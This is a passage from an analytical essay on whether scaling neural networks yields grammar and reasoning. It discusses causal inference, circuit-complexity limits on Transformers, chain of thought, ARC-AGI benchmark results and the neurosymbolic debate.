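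Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir (2024) draw the opposite conclusion from a similar kind of experiment. They treat a network as a neutral way to measure what can be learned from the data. Earlier work had found that networks learn how English questions leave gaps, as in "which papers you filed", where the object of "filed" is missing. Lan and colleagues tested a subtler pattern: English speakers accept "I know which papers you filed without reading", where "reading" also lacks its object, but not "I know who filed the papers without reading". Networks trained on roughly as much text as a child hears did not reliably learn such patterns. One of them improved considerably when the researchers added examples to its training text. This suggests that the network could represent the pattern but that ordinary text contained too little evidence for learning it, as Chomsky argues about the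 language children hear.

Their inference depends on the network being neutral, and McCoy's experiments show that it isn't. Two recurrent networks trained on the same data can generalize in opposite ways because of a small difference in design. If one network fails when trained on only as much language as a child receives, another with different but equally general biases might succeed.

Danny Fox and Katzir (2024) object more broadly to treating language models as theories of human language. They argue that the models, unlike people, do not separate knowledge of grammar from slips in using it, or incorrect sentences from correct but very unlikely ones. Futrell and Mahowald reply that researchers can separate what a network's internal states encode from what it outputs, and that linguists also infer people's knowledge from imperfect behaviour. The dispute has little bearing on what the models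 can do, since Fox and Katzir's objection would stand even if a model's English were perfect.

A model that succeeds after a trillion words can't settle the question about children, because its training text contains an enormous number of the sentences that Chomsky thought children almost never hear. Warstadt suggests that if a model succeeds with fewer advantages than a child, a child could probably succeed too, so the result counts against the need for innate grammar. If the model had far more text, its success implies little about children. Failures with only as much text as a child gets are also hard to interpret, because a child hears intonation, sees what people are talking about and gets replies. The strongest evidence against Chomsky would be a network that learns the difficult patterns, including parasitic gaps, from the speech that one child actually hears.

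## The argument that pattern matching is not reasoning

Statistical learners are best at finding regularities, and grammar is a regularity in sentences, so many doubters could accept that networks learn grammar from text and still expect them to fail at reasoning. In their view, a network answers a question by matching it to similar examples in its training data, whereas someone who reasons can work out an answer that no stored example contains. The objection is hard to test in this loose form, because a system with enough examples will look like it is reasoning most of the time. Judea Pearl made it precise as a claim about what can be learned from data. François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, designed puzzles for which stored examples should be useless. Complexity theorists, who study how much work problems require, asked how many steps a network can take before it answers.

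### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sets out a three-rung ladder of causation in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018).

- **Seeing**, or association, concerns how observing x changes the probability of y, written P(y | x). A shop might ask whether customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.
- **Doing**, or intervention, concerns how likely y is if somebody sets x, whatever would otherwise have determined it. Pearl writes this P(y | do(x)). The shop might ask what would happen to sales of floss if it doubled the price.
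- **Imagining**, or counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened in a case that has already turned out one way. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of someone whose headache has gone and who wonders whether it was the aspirin that stopped it.

To answer questions on one rung, a learner needs information from that rung or a higher one. Pearl and his co-author Dana Mackenzie placed deep learning on the bottom rung along with most animals, according to *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023).

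An invented example shows how seeing differs from doing. A hospital has records of 500 patients with a severe form of a disease and 500 with a mild form. Its doctors gave a drug to 400 of the severe cases and 100 of the mild ones. The table shows how many recovered.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 of 400 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
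| All | 290 of 500 (58%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

P(recovery | drug) is 0.58 and P(recovery | no drug) is 0.70. Someone who learns only that a patient took the drug should therefore expect a worse outcome, because the drug is a sign of severe illness. But the drug helped both the severe and the mild patients. To find out what would happen if everyone took it, the hospital must weight the two groups by their share of all patients, which is half each:

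P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.55

The drug raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points, although the rate was 12 points lower among patients who took it. Severity is a confounder, which means it affects both who gets the drug and who recovers.

This calculation depends on the patients having been severe or mild before they took anything, which the table does not show. Suppose the doctors had tossed a coin to decide whether each patient got the drug, and that "severe" meant a high fever the next day, which the drug often causes. Every count in the table could be the same, but the bottom row would give the right answer, and the drug would lower the recovery rate from 70 to 58 percent. No learner could distinguish these two cases using the counts alone, so it could not tell whether the drug helps. *Causality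 as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the general result that a model trained only on P(Y | X) cannot compute P(Y | do(X)) without further causal knowledge, however large the model and however much data it has.

Experiments don't settle every question on the top rung either. If half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recover in a randomized trial, the trial can't show whether the drug does nothing or both saves everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and harms everyone who would otherwise have recovered.

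The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that language models know only associations. It applies to a learner whose data are like the hospital's table. A language model learns from text, which contains much of the missing causal knowledge, including reports of randomized trials, remarks that doctors save a drug for their sickest patients, and textbook chapters on confounding. As a predictor of words, the model stays on the bottom rung, but the words it learns to predict include people's correct answers to questions about interventions. So the theorem doesn't imply that a language model will fail causal questions that people know how to answer. It does apply where nobody has recorded the causes, but scientists face the same limit there and have to run experiments.

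Tests in 2023 gave mixed results. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that methods using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could identify which of two variables causes the other, such as altitude and temperature, 97 percent of the time on a standard collection of pairs. Earlier algorithms scored 13 points lower, but they used only the numbers, while the language models were given the variables' names. GPT-4 had also memorized part of the collection. Zhijing Jin and colleagues reduced the benefit of memorization by inventing the numbers and sometimes giving the variables nonsense names. On their yes-or-no questions, which covered all three rungs, GPT-4 was right about 62 percent of the time, or 70 percent with a prompt that led it through the formal steps, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4 did poorly on these problems, which are much like the hospital's, but the test predates reasoning models.

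Models can also leave the bottom rung by acting. A model that writes a program during training, runs it and sees the result has carried out a small experiment. This teaches it something about programs, though not about drugs.

### What one pass can compute

Even with perfect data and ideal parameters, a network has a limited number of steps in which to compute its answer. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3), which run one after another, and each layer processes every position of the input in parallel. A longer input therefore adds more parallel computation but no more consecutive steps.

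Complexity theorists analyse this by comparing networks with Boolean circuits, which are loop-free arrangements of logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates can solve with constant depth and a size that grows only polynomially with the input. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that constant-depth Transformers can compute only functions in TC0, according to *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025). *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives a version for the attention used in real models, in which a TC0 circuit can match the network's output to within an exponentially small error.

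Following a ball under five cups is probably outside TC0. Suppose someone puts the ball under one cup and reads out a list of swaps. Tracking the ball takes one step per swap. There is a faster method, which is to combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. It gets through 1,024 swaps in ten rounds, but the number of rounds still grows with the list. Problems that circuits of this gradually increasing depth can solve make up the class NC1, and *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) uses a general form of the cup problem as its standard example. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 contains problems that TC0 does not, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the cup problem for lists of every length. The same seems to hold for deciding whether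 two points in a network are connected, which is the example in *Let Me Think!*

Adding depth to a network is much more effective than adding width. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a network of fixed depth stays within TC0 unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the input. If the number of layers grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the network can decide whether one point can be reached from another in a graph of one-way links.

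This limit is real but weaker than it sounds. Even if each round of pairing took four layers, 96 layers could handle about 16 million swaps. The theorem therefore doesn't explain failures on short lists, which must come from what the network learned. The limit may matter at smaller sizes for problems without a known shortcut like pairing, such as working out what an arbitrary program does.

Chain of thought removes the limit in a simple way. A model makes a new pass for each token it writes, and each pass can read everything the model has already written. If it writes down where the ball is after every swap, each pass has only one easy step to do. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the gain depends on the number of steps:

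- With a number of steps that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, a Transformer gains little. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that it stays within TC0.
- With steps in proportion to the input's length, it can solve the cup problem and any other in which it needs to track a fixed number of possible states.
- With polynomially many steps, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

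With no limit on the number of steps, a Transformer can simulate any Turing machine, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains. The tokens record the machine's state and the contents of its tape, and each pass carries out one step of its computation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that, roughly, a chain of T steps lets a network of constant depth compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. In that paper's experiments, shallow networks did better on serial problems when they wrote out their steps. *Let Me Think!* describes problems on which a model would need exponentially many short chains to match one long one.

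These results concern what a network could do with the right parameters, but training may not find those parameters. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* proves that training finds them for some artificial tasks, such as tracking a state through a sequence of changes, and that the trained network can then handle longer sequences than it trained on. Whether training also finds them for the problems people care about has to be tested by experiment.

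### Long multiplication

Integer multiplication is in TC0, so a Transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size could in principle multiply long numbers in one pass without writing down any working, even though the task seems to need too many steps for that.

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplication. When GPT-4 had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, it got 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit products right, about 4 percent of four-digit ones and essentially no five-digit ones. The researchers also trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It then did almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out the steps. The models' wrong answers often had the correct first or last digits, which can be found with shortcuts.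 The last digit of a product, for example, depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations from their training data and had not learned the procedure.

They also proved that errors accumulate. Long multiplication splits a problem into partial products, each the whole first number times one digit of the second. Suppose a model gets each partial product wrong with some fixed probability, by picking the wrong digit or multiplying wrongly, and then adds the results perfectly. As the second number gets longer, the chance of a wrong answer approaches 1, because errors rarely cancel. A model that gets 95 percent of partial products right has a 60 percent chance of getting 10 in a row right and an 8 percent chance of getting 50 in a row right.

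The proof assumes that the model's error rate on each partial product stays the same as the numbers get longer, and that nobody checks the work. People also make mistakes when multiplying by hand, so their answers would almost certainly be wrong past some length too, but that length is greater and they can check their work. The proof is a good reason to expect any system to get worse on longer problems, but it doesn't show at what length a given system will fail, and a better model may have a much lower error rate.

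In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi (who also co-wrote *Faith and Fate*) and Stuart Shieber taught the procedure to the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers. They trained it on worked solutions, then gradually removed the steps from the training examples until the network wrote only the answer. It got up to 99 percent of nine-digit by nine-digit products right, while the same network with ordinary training could not get beyond four digits. The obstacle in 2023 was therefore ordinary training, which had not found the procedure even though a very small network could learn it.

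### Apple's puzzles

Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, should have done better on problems with many steps. *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested them on puzzles whose size could be increased in small increments. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. The models had to write out every move.

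On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the reasoning models did well with small stacks, but their accuracy collapsed at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. On larger stacks, they wrote shorter chains of thought. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help much. Shojaee and colleagues took the results as evidence of a basic limit on how these models reason.

One objection was that a model could not fit the longest solutions into its answer, since fifteen disks take 32,767 moves. Apple's team had a good reply. The models had failed long before they ran out of room. With eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40, and with ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, it usually came within the first 100. The team also dropped the stacks of more than 12 disks from the experiment.

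*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the test measured the wrong thing. In what its authors call preliminary tests, they asked four models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, and each answer took fewer than 5,000 tokens. But the program is a standard exercise in introductory programming courses, so the models may have mostly recalled it from memory. Their stronger point is that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while finding the shortest solution to Blocks World, another of Apple's puzzles, requires a hard search. A model that manages 100 moves in the Tower of Hanoi and fails after a few in another puzzle may just be worse at searching than at following a rule.

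The River Crossing results had a more basic flaw. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of Apple's versions of this puzzle have no solution, so no model could have passed them. When the follow-up team used only solvable versions, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers. The flaw therefore explains the River Crossing failures but not those on the Tower of Hanoi, where the models still struggled at about eight disks even when the team asked for the solution in stages.

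In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that isn't a reasoning model, to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in more than a million moves without an error. For each move, their program made several separate calls to the model, gave each call only the current position and the previous move, and took a vote. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the result doesn't show whether the model could discover one. It does show that Apple's test largely measured how long a model can do a repetitive task before making a mistake. A model that makes one mistake in every 100 moves has about one chance in 30,000 of finishing a ten-disk puzzle, and voting made mistakes rare enough to complete a million moves.

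### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

In these puzzles the rules are given and the difficulty is in applying them. Chollet cared more about whether a system could find a rule it had never met. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he objects to judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks, because skill depends so much on prior knowledge and experience. With unlimited training data, he writes, an experimenter can "buy" any level of skill for a system without making it better at generalizing. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

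intelligence = average over tasks of [generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalization difficulty measures how far a task goes beyond what the system's priors and experience have prepared it for. By this definition, two programs that play chess equally well are not equally intelligent if one learned from a hundred games and the other from a hundred million.

To test for this ability, Chollet made 1,000 puzzles by hand, called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Melanie Mitchell describes a typical one in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the second is a transformed version of the first, and has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed area, or to continue a pattern until it reaches the edge. The puzzles require only knowledge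 that Chollet thought people have at birth or soon after, such as what an object is. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembered answers should be of little use, and a system that only matches patterns should score close to zero at any size.

That is roughly what happened over four years of scaling. Direct answers from GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024), a software developer, reproduced on his blog. The table gives the later results. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and released a harder second set of puzzles in 2025 and a third in 2026.

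| Date | Test | Score | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% | GPT-3, answering directly |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | GPT-4o, answering directly |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | OpenAI's o3, with long chains of thought |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | o3, with 172 times the compute |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% | Claude Opus 5, a reasoning model |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% | Best score at the time |
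| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | Claude Opus 4.5, with long chains of thought |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | Gemini 3 Pro inside a refinement loop |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | Best score at the time |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% | Best score at the time |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, like-for-like test |

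The jump in 2024 came from generating and checking candidate solutions, not from a larger model answering directly. In June of that year, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example grids and kept the ones that worked. He solved about half of a public set of puzzles this way, while GPT-4o solved almost none when it answered directly. GPT-4o's guesses were good enough as long as something checked them. o3 did much of the generating and checking itself in its chain of thought, which took a lot of compute. OpenAI had also trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles.

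The gains on ARC-AGI-2 came the same way. ARC Prize (2025) credits the best result at the end of 2025 to a refinement loop, a program that has a model propose a solution, tests it on the examples and asks for a better one. The winner of that year's open contest, which limited entrants' spending on computing, scored only 24 percent at 20 cents per puzzle, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per puzzle. Seven months later, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent without such a program.

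### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan ahead. People can solve all of the games. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two models, among the best available in May 2026, scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent.

The scores rose so quickly after that partly because of a dispute over how to run the test. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history into a summary.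 In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with OpenAI's settings. According to The Decoder, Chollet ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as the tester reports them along with the cost.

ARC Prize therefore published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7 percent for the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 percent for the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves, at about $19,000. Constantin (2026) emphasizes this gap in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. But the Provider Adapter harness gave Astra a better memory and no information about the games. The Standard score is the fair one for comparing companies,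 while the Provider Adapter score is better evidence of what a neural system can do, because nothing in Chollet's definition requires a solver to forget its reasoning.

Both scores also show how much the model was working out as it played. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6 percent at its medium reasoning setting and 62.7 percent at its maximum. With its memory preserved, it scored above 98 percent at either setting. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, made up its own shorthand to track the state of play, and needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. Marcus could fairly call that symbol manipulation, but the network wrote the symbols itself. Other teams had explicitly designed symbol manipulation into their agents, which wrote a program to simulate each game and then planned with it. Those agents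 scored 78.4 and 85.1 percent on an easier public set of games in July, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

There are good reasons to discount these scores somewhat. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could have trained it on similar games, though there is no evidence that Anthropic used the actual test. Opus 5 did far better than Claude Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3, but on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, it scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. If Anthropic did train on similar games, that would be buying skill in Chollet's sense. *PotARCin* (2026) raises a similar doubt about ARC-AGI-1, where a model may produce the right grid once without having learned the rule well enough to reuse it. *PotARCin* therefore has models apply the same rule in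 several closely related ways.

Chollet's definition also implies that no ARC score could show that a model is as intelligent as a person, because the model has learned from trillions of words of text and the person has not. A score of 99.9 percent is consistent with that part of his argument, but it contradicts the prediction people drew from it, that networks trained on examples would not be able to work out new rules.

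### How far the limits reach

The limits that held up apply when a model answers without writing out intermediate steps. If the complexity theorists' conjectures are right, a Transformer cannot follow an arbitrarily long chain of dependent steps in a single pass, and making its layers wider does not help. GPT-3 and GPT-4o failed at almost every ARC puzzle when they answered directly, and the models of 2023 could not multiply long numbers that way. Researchers who reported these failures were right, and by 2024 larger models had not fixed them without other changes.

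The mistake was to extend these limits from a single pass through a network to neural systems in general. Most people can't multiply two five-digit numbers in their heads without a pause, but nobody concludes that people can't reason. Doubters had to assume either that developers would keep asking models for immediate answers, or that a system is no longer a neural network if it takes its own earlier output as input. The first assumption was out of date by early 2022, when researchers at Google published work on chain-of-thought prompting. The second depends on what counts as scaling, which is a question about how reasoning models are trained.

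Pearl's theorem and the accumulation of errors are different, because they apply to every system, including people. Nobody can learn the effect of a drug from the hospital's table alone, and anyone who makes mistakes at a constant rate will fail at a long enough task. So neither is a reason to expect machines to stop improving before they reason as well as people.

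## Whether today's reasoning systems count as scaled neural networks

A reasoning model that reads its own earlier output is still a neural network, but no laboratory produced one just by enlarging GPT-3. Developers added a new stage of training, and many of the best systems also run programs while they work. So whether the doubters were right that scaling would fall short depends partly on which of these changes count as scaling.

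People use the word "scaling" in at least three ways. In the narrow sense, it means using more text and computation for pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict the next word. The middle sense adds reinforcement learning and chains of thought, as long as they happen inside the same kind of network. The wide sense also includes the software around the network, such as programs that run the model's code, search among its proposals or check its answers.

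Writers often leave it unclear which reading they have in mind. Marcus quotes a May 2022 post in which Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" That sounds like the narrow reading, but the post was about Gato, a network that DeepMind had trained on text, games, images and robot control, and de Freitas went on to ask for better memory and new kinds of data as well as bigger models.

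### More text and more computation

In March 2022, Marcus began arguing that scaling had diminishing returns, in an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He wrote that the scaling laws measured how well a network predicts words, not how well it comprehends them, and that they were "mere observations that might not hold forever". In February 2025, he concluded in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that "pure scaling has not worked". He cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said that current models were reaching the same ceiling, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had called the scaling laws empirical observations, not physical laws. He also cited xAI's Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and still gave him a report of an earthquake in Montana that never happened.

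GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released later that month, is a better test because it was very large but lacked the new reasoning training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table gives some of Epoch AI's scores.

| Model | Released | Reasoning model | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
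| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | No | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 139.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes | 162.5 |

GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 but 5 points lower than o1, which was already two months old. Many people took this as a sign that more pretraining no longer helped much. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow checked whether GPT-4.5 had fallen below the trend set by Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight Llama 3 text models of very different sizes within eight months, so the differences in their performance should come mostly from size. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and it matched or beat what the Llama trend predicted. On this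 evidence, pretraining was still improving models at the old rate when a cheaper method overtook it.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that companies could not have kept up the old pace anyway. Each earlier GPT had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, and at that rate GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations. Josh You of Epoch estimated that this would take at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 specialized chips that OpenAI had at the start of 2025, and probably more. The article's author copy-edited the Epoch analysis that was a key source for it, so the article is not independent of Epoch. It also reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals, which fits Marcus's argument.

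On the narrow reading, the sceptics' predictions from 2018 to 2022 held up fairly well. Marcus said that more data and compute for text prediction would not be enough, and every model to set a new high on Epoch's index since late 2024 has relied on something beyond these. Networks that answered at once stayed near zero on Chollet's ARC puzzles for four years. LeCun and Browning's claim that language alone would never approximate human intelligence also stands, though partly because developers stopped relying on language alone. But even on this reading, the prediction that larger models would be smart only in the ways GPT-3 was has failed. Non-reasoning models continued to gain about 6 points a year on the index, so anyone who expected a plateau was wrong. These models had also learned from human ratings, so none of them is a pure test of text prediction.

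### More training for the same network

In rough outline, reinforcement learning for reasoning starts with the model writing many attempts at a problem with a known answer. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against tests. The training procedure then changes the weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more probable, without anyone having to specify those steps.

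The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained network as DeepSeek-V3, which it had released less than a month earlier. R1 scores almost 7 points higher on Epoch's index, which is more than a year's progress at the rate non-reasoning models were improving. Because the two models share an architecture and pretraining text, the difference must come from the later training and the longer chains of thought that it produces.

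This training also used much less compute at first. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that laboratories used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on all later training. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further, while newer methods could match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of further training. OpenAI probably scaled up the later stage as far as it could on a smaller model, so GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. These figures are rough outside estimates, since OpenAI does not publish its own.

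Marcus takes this finding, that a better model used less compute, to mean that scaling had run out. Others argue that scaling had moved to a different stage of training. By one estimate that Epoch cites, laboratories could increase the compute for this later stage tenfold every four months, which would turn a $2 million run into a $200 million run in eight months. Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research computing, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Epoch concluded that the later stage would soon cost as much as pretraining, and that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

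According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, although the figures from before 2023 are very uncertain. Reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. The estimated break came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so either it is hard to date precisely or something else contributed. The size of a point is also partly a convention. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same size as the step from 115 to 130.

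This evidence has a more serious limit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures, but all three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The fourth, which gives a model five attempts at an unusual machine-learning task and no outside tools, showed no change, though it had little data from before reasoning models. Marcus had raised this objection a year earlier, arguing that companies demonstrated reasoning models on mathematics and code because they could generate unlimited checked examples there, and that the method would probably work less well in the open-ended world. He was right about where the gains were largest. He prefers a test that he proposed in 2014 and described to Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, in which a system watches a new film and explains why the characters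 acted as they did and why a line is funny. No simple program can mark those answers, so a high score would be strong evidence that the method extends beyond checkable problems.

Marcus also counts the new training as a success for his side. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he writes that the need for new techniques confirms his 2022 essay, and that R1's "rule-based reward system" is a neurosymbolic technique. The first claim is correct if scaling means pretraining. The second is weaker, because the rules mark R1's answers during training and play no part when somebody uses the model. Pretraining has a rule too, since a program checks which token really came next, and nobody called GPT-3 neurosymbolic for that reason. Marcus concedes in the same essay that in 2022 he did not foresee how well a system such as OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might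 work.

If reinforcement learning counts as scaling, several of the older claims are false. Researchers who took SCAN to show that networks needed more built-in structure were wrong about what reasoning would require, because R1 has the same structure as V3. Those who took ARC to show that training on examples could not produce a system that works out new rules were also wrong. Marcus's warning that errors and fabrications would persist holds up better, since reasoning models still make things up. Bender and Koller's argument about form does not apply to networks trained with reinforcement learning.

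Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who did much to start the race for scale, holds a position that fits neither camp. In late 2024 he told a machine-learning conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, though with very big computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and said the models generalize far worse than people. Marcus cites the 2024 remarks to support his own view, but Sutskever was looking for better ways for networks to learn and did not propose adding rules or symbols.

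### Programs around the network

The strongest claim that the doubters were right concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In March 2026 a packaging error exposed its source code, about 512,000 lines according to TechTalks' *Why harness engineering is becoming the new AI moat* (2026). The code manages the model's tools, memory and repeated attempts. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to a 3,167-line file consisting largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," he wrote. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He called this a massive vindication of what he had argued for 25 years.

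The leak shows that Anthropic's engineers wrote a great deal of ordinary software around the model, but not how much of Claude Code's skill comes from that software. Measuring that would require running a weaker model in the same software, and the same model in simpler software, and comparing the results. Marcus reports no such test. The ARC results are a partial substitute. The best ARC-AGI-2 score of 2025 depended on a hand-written refinement loop, and seven months later Claude Opus 5 did much better without one.

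Marcus's standard for calling a system neurosymbolic is also very broad. Every language model has run inside a conventional program that picks a token, adds it to the text and calls the network again. If that is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, then GPT-3 was neurosymbolic, and nobody has ever used the purely neural system that Marcus predicted would fail.

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) count code interpreters inside language-model systems as a neurosymbolic approach. They complain that companies don't always acknowledge this, and that people therefore credit the network with reasoning it cannot do alone. In a footnote, they leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. They say that neurosymbolic methods are probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.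 Much of their evidence that networks reason poorly comes from tests of 2022 to 2025, including Apple's puzzles, so it predates the best current models.

Their clearest example is Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. A language model suggests additions to a geometric figure, such as an extra line, and a hand-built deduction engine works out everything that follows. In DeepMind's AlphaProof, a network proposes proof steps and Lean, a proof-checking language, accepts or rejects them. Together, the 2024 versions of these hybrids reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard with reasoning models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English, without a deduction engine or a proof checker.

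Hybrids still have a clear advantage when engineers know the structure of a task in advance. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a Tufts University experiment in which robots solved the Tower of Hanoi. With three blocks, a network joined to a symbolic planner succeeded 95 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the best purely neural controller. With four blocks, which neither system had trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78 percent of the time and the neural controllers never finished. The hybrid also used far less energy. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, taught a hybrid to answer questions about objects in a scene with a tenth of 700,000 training examples. These results fit Manning's argument that structure reduces the data a system needs. Marcus grants that the Tufts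 system is purpose-built and that a general system would have to construct such a planner itself.

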